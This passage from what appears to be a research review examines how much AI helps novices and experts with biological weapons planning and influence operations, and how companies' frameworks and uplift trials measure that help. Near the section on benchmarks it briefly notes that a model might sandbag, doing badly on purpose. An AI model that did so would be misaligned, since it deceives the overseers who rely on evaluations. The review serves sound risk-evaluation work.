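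*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an academic review from September 2026, concludes from the laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution remain substantial barriers. It was published before the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion but does not overturn it.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what an attacker would have to achieve. Ouagrham-Gormley mostly studies programmes that tried to build a military weapon, and those programmes needed expert judgement at many points. Jia and colleagues consider the least demanding act that could still do serious harm. Both could be right about their own case. The crux is whether the least demanding act needs only basic skills. Researchers can't responsibly settle that in public, because a convincing demonstration would itself be dangerous.

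### Trained biologists with newer models

Experts might gain more from AI than novices, because they already have the hands-on skills and can catch more of its mistakes. The evidence on trained people covers only written plans and comes mostly from system cards, the reports AI companies publish on a new model's abilities and risks.

For its April 2026 system card, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons to write a complete plan for a difficult, published virology procedure. Each had 16 hours. Graders checked the plans for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

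| Who wrote the plans | Number of plans | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet, but even the best plan had two critical failures. Cutting the failures from seven to two leaves an expert with less to find and fix, but as in Kremer's model, it doesn't help if the remaining two go unnoticed. According to Anthropic, a perfect plan would still not be enough, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

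The groups were small and the conditions varied, which may be why people with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5. Working alone, the agent did about as well as biologists with doctorates who used the same model, which suggests that the human partner may add little.

In a second trial, ten similar biologists used Mythos Preview to draw up plans for a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by AI. Sometimes a participant proposed an unworkable idea, and the model elaborated on it without objecting. Specialists in virology and defence, by contrast, could usually produce a largely feasible plan. Anthropic therefore describes the model as multiplying abilities people already have, which amounts to speeding up their work.

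Several of these specialists thought the model helped most in the areas they knew least about. One of them pointed out that they might have overrated its help there, because people don't notice mistakes in an area they don't know. The same doubt applies to any study that asks novices how useful AI was.

A test in the September 2026 system card suggests that AI can partly replace a specialist colleague. Anthropic and an outside partner asked five teams how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled in using AI. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists.

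The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. There was no comparison group without AI, so the generalists might have done nearly as well without it, although seven of nine participants said the task would then have been impossible. The generalists also had doctorates, so the result is better evidence about moving between neighbouring fields than about starting with no background.

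The specialists could still spot errors, and they noticed a conflict between parts of a plan that the model had not mentioned. In the company's other exercises, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while users who didn't tended to carry them forward. Some of the figures the model gave confidently turned out to be guesses.

November's model, Claude Mythos 5.2, sped up planning work more than an earlier model had. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results of two planning exercises with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one exercise and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, or about 120 hours at eight hours a day, compared with 8.4 days for the work done with the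 earlier model.

No plan scored above three out of ten for feasibility. The model helped people produce far more in the time they had, but did much less to make their plans workable. It misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model did not cross the company's next biological risk threshold, but doubts that this kind of test would give advance warning of a model that did.

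*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) found a similar weakness in ordinary drug-discovery and genomics research. It gave AI agents the evidence available at the time of 20 decisions in real laboratory records and asked what to do next. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent may have lost marks for a different but reasonable choice.

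A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge. Experienced scientists can often supply such a hint without thinking, because they know which detail looks odd, but a novice with the same model probably can't. While this lasts, AI will be more useful to people who already have some training.

### The missing trial

There appears to be no published trial of experienced biologists working at the bench with and without AI, which is a serious gap. The bench studies tested novices, and the studies of trained people assessed only written plans. The closest case in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* is a report of junior researchers who completed gene-editing experiments with an AI system's guidance. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how they would have done on their own.

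People between novice and expert may matter most. The review suggests that someone with basic university training could gain more from AI than a complete beginner, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The Active Site trial found no sign that participants' earlier experience changed how much AI helped them grow cells. But all of them were close to beginners, so the trial could hardly have found a difference between beginners and graduates. Biology graduates also far outnumber virologists, so a gain among graduates could add more capable people than the same gain among experts.

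Robots could make manual skill less important for everyone. In the studies the review covers, AI systems have written working instructions for laboratory robots, and one robotic system grew cells about as well as people do by hand. Someone using such equipment no longer needs steady hands, but few lone offenders have access to it. A company that rents out automated laboratories can also check who its customers are and what they order.

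A repeat of the Active Site trial with current models would show how much of the 2025 result came from bad advice. If novices now completed the core sequence several times as often with AI as without it, the prediction for biology would have failed. If AI gave them workable plans and most of them still failed at the bench, the evidence that manual skill is a barrier would be much stronger than it is now.

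## Influence operations: cheap content and scarce audiences

The people behind an influence operation try to sway public opinion while hiding who they are or what they want. Unlike a novice in a laboratory, they need an audience to succeed. They have to produce content, keep up believable accounts, reach people and change their minds. The prediction was that AI would take over producing text and images early and winning attention and trust late, so output would grow much faster than audiences.

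Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) forecast in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that language models would lower the cost of propaganda and bring in new actors. The paper grew out of a workshop held more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Lower costs don't guarantee new actors, because cheaper content also helps an agency that already has staff, accounts and followers.

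### A propaganda site adopts AI

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) showed Americans articles written by either foreign propagandists or GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Even this old model's articles were highly persuasive, judging by how many readers agreed with their main claim. They were more persuasive when a person fluent in English helped, so language skill was still useful.

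In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia, as part of a propaganda network. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared nearly 23,000 of its articles from before and after its operators began using AI. Output doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and in a survey experiment the later articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

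A before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other causes, such as a bigger budget. Researchers gave survey respondents the articles to read, so the survey doesn't show how many would have found them on their own. Doubling the number of articles of the same quality doubles their effect only if the number of readers also doubles. DCWeekly already had state backing, so this is a case of AI speeding up an existing operation.

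### Who ran the operations, and who saw them

AI companies' threat reports cover more operators. They rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 operations stay on one platform and don't spread beyond their own accounts. Category 2 operations use several platforms but still show no sign of reaching real communities. Category 3 operations reach several communities on several platforms, and category 4 operations get their material into mainstream media.

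The table combines cases from four reports published in 2026. OpenAI investigated the Rybar network and the operations aimed at Argentina and Africa for its February report. The campaign about US technology policy comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), and the fake think tank from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Anthropic reported the Malaysian, Iranian and Bangladeshi cases in September.

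| Operation | Who ran it | Observed reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged cult leader in Argentina | Russian speakers and a hired operator in Pakistan | Single-digit reactions to most Facebook posts; some articles in regional news | Low 4 |
| Pro-Russian articles in Africa | A user in Russia who answered to a manager | One page with 3,000 followers; articles on news sites | Low 4 |
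| Posts for Rybar, a pro-Russian network | People linked to the network | 57 to 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| Criticism of US data centres and tariffs | Two Chinese groups, one probably a private contractor for provincial governments | Little or none | 1 |
| Fake think tank ranking countries' "sovereignty" | Operators in Russia | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
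| Election platform for Malaysia | A technology company in Istanbul | No sign of real communities | 2 |
| Iranian "soft war" campaigns | People working in or for three state propaganda bodies | Shared by sympathetic channels | 3 |
| Fabricated news in Bangladesh | One person | No sign of a wider audience | 3 |

The ratings measure where material appeared, not how many people saw or believed it. The Argentine operation scored higher than Rybar because news sites carried some of its articles, although Rybar almost certainly had far more readers. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in category 3 because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the viewers of the accounts that posted them.

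The Rybar case comes closest to an experiment on what determines reach. A user asked ChatGPT for seven short posts at once, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57, on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concludes that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The larger account also got more than three times as many views per follower, and the posts were worded differently, so follower count doesn't explain the whole difference. But better wording could not plausibly have given the small account 150,000 views.

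A large staff doesn't guarantee an audience either. OpenAI banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. The reports described an organisation with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own computers. One unit claimed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. The group also targeted Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, but none of the campaign videos OpenAI found on one YouTube channel had more than four views.

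Operators who already had an audience did better. Anthropic found people using Claude to write and edit for Russian state-media outlets, including Sputnik and RT. One post that matched Claude's output had about 2,000 views, and other material aired. Anthropic says one employee could produce far more with Claude than alone, but it doesn't know what share of the outlets' output involved Claude.

Google's findings are similar. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that operators from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia used Google's Gemini models for research, writing and translation, with no evidence of successful automation. In May, the group thought the operators had become better at building tools for their work, but still saw no breakthrough. Investigators had not found the Gemini-written content in circulation in either edition.

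One possible reason people keep paying for propaganda that hardly anyone reads is that clients and managers can count posts more easily than changed minds. Instructions in the Argentine operation set a daily number of posts and required daily progress reports. The Istanbul company's software tracked the millions of likes and views that its own fake accounts generated. AI makes such numbers easier to produce, so some of the growth in output may impress the people paying for it more than it impresses the public.

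### Better than a champion debater

The prediction that AI would win trust late, as it would attention, was wrong for persuasion in text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the position the model argued for, and those who had started out opposed moved 15.2 points.

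The persuasive effect depended little on the user's skill. A basic instruction to be persuasive produced a shift of 8.3 points, while the most effective of eight sets of instructions produced 10.6. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This somewhat eases the fear that AI will find the one argument that will sway each voter, though a future system might use such information better.

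A year later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They paid the persuaders well and gave the best ones time to prepare. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
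|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI seems to be more persuasive than human debaters mainly because it produces more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters with extra coaching disappeared. The number of checkable claims a group made correlated closely with how persuasive it was. Accuracy mattered less, since participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

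AI also persuaded people to donate more to charity. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Even a 1.9-point shift across the whole electorate could matter in a close election, but the effect was limited to people who had the conversation.

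None of these experiments compared novices who had AI with novices who didn't. But if a basic instruction produces most of the effect, a beginner who finds someone willing to talk could probably match an expert in a text conversation.

### Finding someone willing to talk

The participants were online workers who signed up for a paid study. In the 2025 experiments they could stop after two exchanges and still collect the fee, but they stayed for about seven exchanges and nine minutes on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest. The payment got them to start, however, and an operation aimed at the public has to find its own way to do that.

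The format that persuades each person most may therefore not change the most minds. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation moved opinions by about ten points and a 200-word message by about seven. Suppose, using invented audience figures, that 100,000 people come across an operation, and 100 of them stay for a full conversation while 2,000 read a short message to the end. If the experimental effects held, the message would produce about 14 times as much total opinion change.

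total shift = people who take part × average shift

The conversations produce 100 × 10 = 1,000 points in total, and the messages produce 2,000 × 7 = 14,000. The conversations would need fourteen times as many participants to match the messages. Making the conversations twice as persuasive would raise their total to only 2,000.

Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call voluntary attention a critical bottleneck. In the 2026 paper, they add that the number of people who see online content varies far more than how persuasive each viewer finds it. As in the weak-link model, more content adds little while audiences remain scarce.

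Some organisations don't face this bottleneck because they already have an audience. People ask popular chatbots about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company running one could favour one side by deciding which positions its models will argue for. Political campaigns also exchange text messages with voters. These companies and campaigns aren't unskilled newcomers, so easier persuasion could give the most influence to organisations that already have plenty.

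### Swarms and sceptics

The main warning about future influence operations concerns groups of AI personas that work together. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that such systems can coordinate without human direction, join communities and fabricate consensus. The Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy* identifies the illusion of widespread agreement as the main danger, because people adjust their opinions and norms to what they think others believe.

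If real members accept an AI-run persona into an existing group, it would bypass part of the audience problem, because it would have the group's attention without needing followers of its own. It also may not need to win a long argument, since a few casual remarks from several apparent neighbours could make a view look normal. AI would do the work of maintaining believable accounts, which has so far taken a lot of staff.

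Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that the fears were overblown because misinformation was already plentiful and most people consume little of it, so a larger supply would change little. Daepp et al. (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, and in India also influencers, political consultants and advertisers. Their findings give some support to a less alarming view. Deception, they found, was neither the main reason for using AI in propaganda nor the main way it had an effect, and they concluded that talk of "deepfakes" had too much influence on which misuse people prepared for.

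The threat reports fit the sceptics' argument about supply. In the persuasion experiments, conversations with AI changed people's opinions, which counts against the stronger claim that better content makes no difference either. The two camps are also closer than they seem, since Christopher Summerfield signed the swarm warning and co-wrote both persuasion papers, which include passages on how hard it is to get attention.

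The main question is whether automated personas can gain and keep acceptance in real communities. Known operations have had little visible success. Most of the Argentine operation's comments appeared under its own articles. In the campaign against Takaichi, the operators themselves reported that platforms removed almost 200 accounts within days. The Istanbul company managed about 1,000 fake accounts, but Anthropic found no sign that they had reached real communities. However, these networks were fairly crude, and investigators caught them. A swarm of personas that passed for ordinary people might never be detected, so the lack of a known success is only weak evidence that swarms don't work.

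### New amateurs or busier professionals?

So far AI seems mainly to have made states, their media and their contractors more productive. Most of the operators in the table worked for an institution, answered to a manager or had a client. Anthropic judges that the Iranian users produced plans and materials that would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. But much of an operation's work can still happen outside the chatbot. The Russian think tank's operators used ChatGPT mostly for promotional posts, and its website relied on other people's research. In a sample of 36 articles from the site, 34 were copies.

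AI may still be bringing new companies into influence operations, as forecast. In Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea said AI had cut the cost of entry enough for "a lot more firms" to offer these services. The cases in Istanbul, China and Pakistan show that such firms and freelancers use AI, but not whether they could have entered the business without it. A small firm that needs fewer writers and translators is also a different kind of newcomer from an amateur with no experience.

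The Bangladeshi operator is the best candidate for someone whom AI made capable of running an influence operation. This person ran a largely automated system that produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of a party that had lost power. But the system relied on custom software, which suggests the operator had at least some technical skill. Anthropic couldn't identify all the channels that carried the videos, so the audience may have been larger than it found.

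As with scams, the evidence probably undercounts amateurs, because AI companies can spot a network more easily than one person. They may also miss professionals who run models on their own computers. OpenAI learned of the Chinese operation's internal work only because someone asked ChatGPT to polish the reports. Still, if many amateurs were reaching large audiences with covert campaigns, journalists, platforms or rival politicians should have exposed more of them, even without access to chat logs.

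The difficulty of finding an audience offers much less protection when the target is a single person. The Chinese status reports described fake accounts that insulted dissidents, a false obituary for one of them and bogus complaints meant to get other dissidents' accounts suspended. According to the reports, some targets posted less or gave up. OpenAI couldn't confirm most of this, but a harassing post can work even if only its victim reads it. One person with a grudge could use AI to do some of the same things without followers, staff or a budget. Newcomers are therefore more likely to matter in harassment than in campaigns to change public opinion.

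## How uplift is measured, and for whom

Before newcomers can use a model, AI companies have to judge how dangerous it could be. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety framework that describes which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company would then take. The frameworks differ on whose abilities a model has to improve to count as dangerous, which affects what an evaluator should measure.

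### What the frameworks ask

For biology and chemistry, the criterion in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done without the model. Novices here have "a basic relevant technical background", so the term excludes complete beginners. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

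| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | People with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if AI does all the work | A highly dangerous new threat, or full automation of a regulated or new one | Not stated |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Obtaining and using a potentially catastrophic weapon | Not stated |
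| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Google, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |

Google's wording is about resources, which are different from skill. A skilled person may not have the money for a laboratory, while someone with money can hire skilled people if there is a market for them. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is about a shortage of specialists. It depends on whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could use AI in place of a specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world.

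Anthropic revised that threshold in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it had added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs". An assurance that a model is below the company's thresholds can therefore mean different things in different years.

None of these weapons thresholds specifies how many people AI has to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same objection applies to Anthropic's phrase "significantly help".

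OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't mention the user's skill. The criteria for the higher one include whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach that threshold. Leaving out the user's skill fits the chain model of delegation, in which the user's skill at the hidden steps stops mattering once AI can do them all. Evaluators can test such a threshold without recruiting novices, although a novice might not know how to give the model the tools and access it needs.

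Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect future models and to bring together its safeguards for training and release. The 2025 version leaves out persuasion because OpenAI did not think it met the definition of severe harm. Google has a threshold for manipulation but calls it exploratory.

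### Benchmarks, trials and graded plans

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises that the model attempts alone. It is the cheapest test, and a company can run it on every new model. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, to check the result.

Benchmarks are better for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A model that fails a virology exam probably won't help a novice much, but one that passes may still give advice the novice can't follow. Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site laboratory trial, explains in a post for METR that companies used to rule out danger by showing that models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so their scores can no longer rule it out. Even a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model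 might be sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose.

A controlled trial randomly gives some participants access to AI and compares them with the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also having AI do the task alone, to show whether people add anything or merely pass on the model's answers. They propose a second ratio for this:

S = (human with AI) / (the better of human alone and AI alone)

On the molecular biology test that Zhang and colleagues used, novices with AI scored about half as high as the best model alone, so S was about 0.5. When S is this low, uplift could grow without a better model if users learned to interfere less.

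In the third method, specialists grade plans that people wrote with or without AI. This lets researchers study trained people, as well as activities that nobody could safely carry out. But a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean a plan is more likely to work. If every part has to be right, a plan that improves from 30% to 60% of the available points may still have no chance of working. Counting critical failures, as Anthropic did in its trials with biologists, is closer to the O-ring model.

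Experts sometimes grade a model's answers without any comparison group. Vaccaro and colleagues cite Google, which had specialists judge whether Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about weapons of mass destruction. Such a test can't show whether a search engine would have done as well. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly criticize red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model, because it usually ends once they succeed, so nobody finds out whether a person could use the output.

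Public evidence on how much AI helps with harmful tasks was thin in January 2026. Of the nine public evaluations in a list compiled that month, four did not report how many people took part, and only one released its data. The reported uplift ratios ranged from 0.94 to 2.5.

### Differences and ratios

When each participant either succeeds or fails, evaluators can use two measures from medical statistics. If p₁ is the share who succeed with AI and p₀ the share who succeed without it, then:

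risk difference = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁ / p₀

"Risk" here means the chance of the outcome. The risk ratio is the same as U, the uplift ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose. In the Active Site trial, completion rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, which gives a difference of −1.4 percentage points and a risk ratio of 0.79.

Vaccaro and colleagues advise planning a trial around the smallest effect that would cause concern, and give U ≥ 5 as an example. But U can't reach 5 on a task that more than a fifth of people can do unaided, and a much smaller ratio could be alarming if many people are involved.

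The percentage-point difference is easier to convert into a number of people. Righetti uses 15 percentage points as an example of larger uplift that a future trial might find, which would mean about one extra success for every seven people who get access. From a baseline of 7%, it would also be roughly a threefold increase.

### What task models imply for a trial

In Autor and Thompson's model, AI doesn't qualify any newcomers until it automates the hardest task. In practice, people who are just short of the required skill should benefit first. A trial of complete beginners could therefore find no uplift even when AI already enables people with a year or two of relevant study. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds concern people with some training, but nobody in the Active Site trial had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience.

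The baseline depends on what the control group may use. The frameworks measure uplift against the tools of 2021 or a world without generative AI, but a control group today uses an internet full of AI-written pages. If those pages help, the trial will understate uplift as the frameworks define it. A fixed baseline is still useful, because comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total increase. If five successive models each raise success by a factor of 1.3, together they raise it almost fourfold. A company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what it adds to the models already available. Google considers this when it judges whether its precautions are sufficient.

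A trial on ordinary cybercrime should also let the control group buy help, but one on a lone person planning mass violence should not.

Testing single tasks can understate or overstate how much AI helps with the whole activity. Suppose AI raises success from 50% to 60% at each of five independent steps. The chance of completing all five then rises from 3.1% to 7.8%, or to about 2.5 times what it was. If AI instead triples success at one step but participants always fail at another, a test of the improved step will show a gain even though participants still can't complete the whole activity.

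Longer trials give both groups time to learn. Uplift may shrink as people without AI catch up, in which case AI has mostly saved its users time, or it may grow as people with AI learn to use it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest varying participants' training with the model, the tools connected to it and how much they can practice, so that a trial covers more than first-time users. How long a trial should last also depends on the offender, because a fraudster who needs money this month may give up sooner than someone with a grudge, who may keep learning for a year.

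For ethical reasons, trials use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so evaluators have to show that uplift on the stand-in predicts uplift on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. Their standard for a valid stand-in is unclear. They suggest in one place that it should explain at least 25% of the variation in uplift on the dangerous task, but elsewhere they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Their full check requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which the stand-in was supposed to avoid. In practice, evaluators would have to test how well stand-ins predict uplift on safer tasks and assume that the relationship holds for dangerous ones.

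### When almost nobody finishes

A trial can include many people and still have few successes to compare. Suppose five of 76 people succeed without AI and ten of 77 succeed with it. The ratio of success rates is about 2, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 5.6, so AI could have had no effect or a very large one. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 1.4 to 2.8.

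Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least 95% power, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives roughly these sizes:

| Success without AI → with AI | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% → 80% | 2 | 36 |
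| 5% → 25% | 5 | 80 |
| 5% → 10% | 2 | 720 |
| 0.5% → 1% | 2 | 7,700 |

The Active Site trial was about the right size to detect a fivefold increase from a 5% baseline, but far too small to detect a doubling reliably.

The trial was more informative about the difference in success rates than about their ratio. A rough calculation from its counts gives an interval from about ten percentage points worse with AI to seven points better. The results are consistent with AI having doubled the success rate, but they make a gain of 15 points very unlikely for the people, tasks and models tested.

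Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for results like this. Before the trial, researchers state how large a difference would matter. Afterwards, they check whether the data exclude a difference that large, instead of treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. The Active Site result would pass if the smallest difference that mattered were 15 points, but not if it were five.

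They also want researchers to report results both with and without strict corrections for testing many outcomes, because the corrections can hide real dangers. Reporting uncorrected results will produce more false alarms, which also do harm if they lead a company to block legitimate scientific questions.

### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The panel, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, had 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table gives the median forecasts for completing the core tasks from the superforecasters, the virologists and the whole panel. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two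 groups. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. But their medians imply a smaller relative gain from AI than the superforecasters' medians do, and that ratio was closer to the actual result. There were only 17 virologists, so this could easily be chance. Still, how much experts overestimated uplift can depend on how it is measured.

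Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. They had estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change was small compared with the original disagreement, in which the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

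In the first survey, forecasters had also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk then rose to 0.7%, so they expected a fivefold gain in the laboratory to slightly more than double the risk. It makes sense that the risk would rise by less than the success rate, because an attack also requires a motive and materials. The definition of an outbreak also included accidents, such as leaks from professional laboratories, which have little to do with novices' skills.

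The forecasters expected that in actual repeats of the trial, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These predictions look low. They came before RAND and SecureBio's reanalysis, and if better plans from newer models doubled the success rate, it would already be about 10%.

### Experts first, or novices in greater numbers?

One objection to the frameworks' emphasis on people with basic training is that experts will gain first. Experts can use partial help because they can complete the steps AI can't and catch its mistakes. A company that tests only novices may learn about a dangerous capability only after skilled groups have used it for some time. Those groups could also do more damage with each success.

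Some trained people seem to be trying to use AI to cause harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording leaves open what the scientists intended, and the case doesn't show how much the models helped them. But it is a reason not to assume that everyone with advanced training is harmless.

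The reply is that there are far more people with little training, so even a tiny improvement among them could add more capable people:

extra capable people = number in the group × risk difference

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the share of 10,000 experts who could complete a harmful activity from 20% to 30%. That adds 1,000 capable people. If it also raises the share among five million people with basic training from 0.01% to 0.1%, it adds another 4,500. If harmful motives are equally common in both groups, the less trained group adds more than four times as many potential offenders. But if each expert could do ten times as much damage as a less trained person, the experts would account for more of the additional harm.

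The argument from numbers relies on gains that trials can hardly measure. To detect a rise in the success rate from 0.01% to 0.1% with 95% power, a trial would need about 18,000 people in each group. With 80 per group, most likely nobody would succeed, with or without AI. Evaluators would have to infer such a gain from the steps people completed, or from the results of people with more training.

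Expert uplift seems more useful as an early warning, while uplift among people with basic training matters more for estimating how many people could eventually cause harm. A null result for complete beginners is weak evidence about either group. But expert trials are harder to run, which is one of the lessons Righetti drew from the Active Site study.

### Trials of last year's models

In the METR post, Righetti draws on the experience of running the trial to argue that many dangers call for more difficult studies, such as ones testing whether AI helps teams of experts develop new weapons. These are difficult because there are few experts to recruit, and success is harder to define without an established procedure to compare their work with. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

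Cost was less of an obstacle than finding people who could run the trial. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for another, but it took four people's full attention for more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for the same participants to use would be relatively cheap.

Even a good trial measures a model's ability together with participants' skill at using it, so it may underestimate how much the model will help once users have more practice or outside developers build better tools around it. OpenAI allows for this by treating any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because reliable filters can take months to build.

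Uplift trials are too slow for the industry's release schedule. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether the benchmarks companies use in the meantime still predict real uplift. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards.

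Vaccaro and colleagues would go further and estimate uplift from benchmark scores with a formula fitted to past trials:

U = β₁ × benchmark 1 + β₂ × benchmark 2 + …

Each β is the weight of one benchmark in the prediction. A company could then reserve human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. So far there are too few comparable trials to fit such a formula with any confidence. The formula would also fail if models already score close to 100% on its benchmarks, or if uplift jumps once AI can do the last hard step, as the task models predict.

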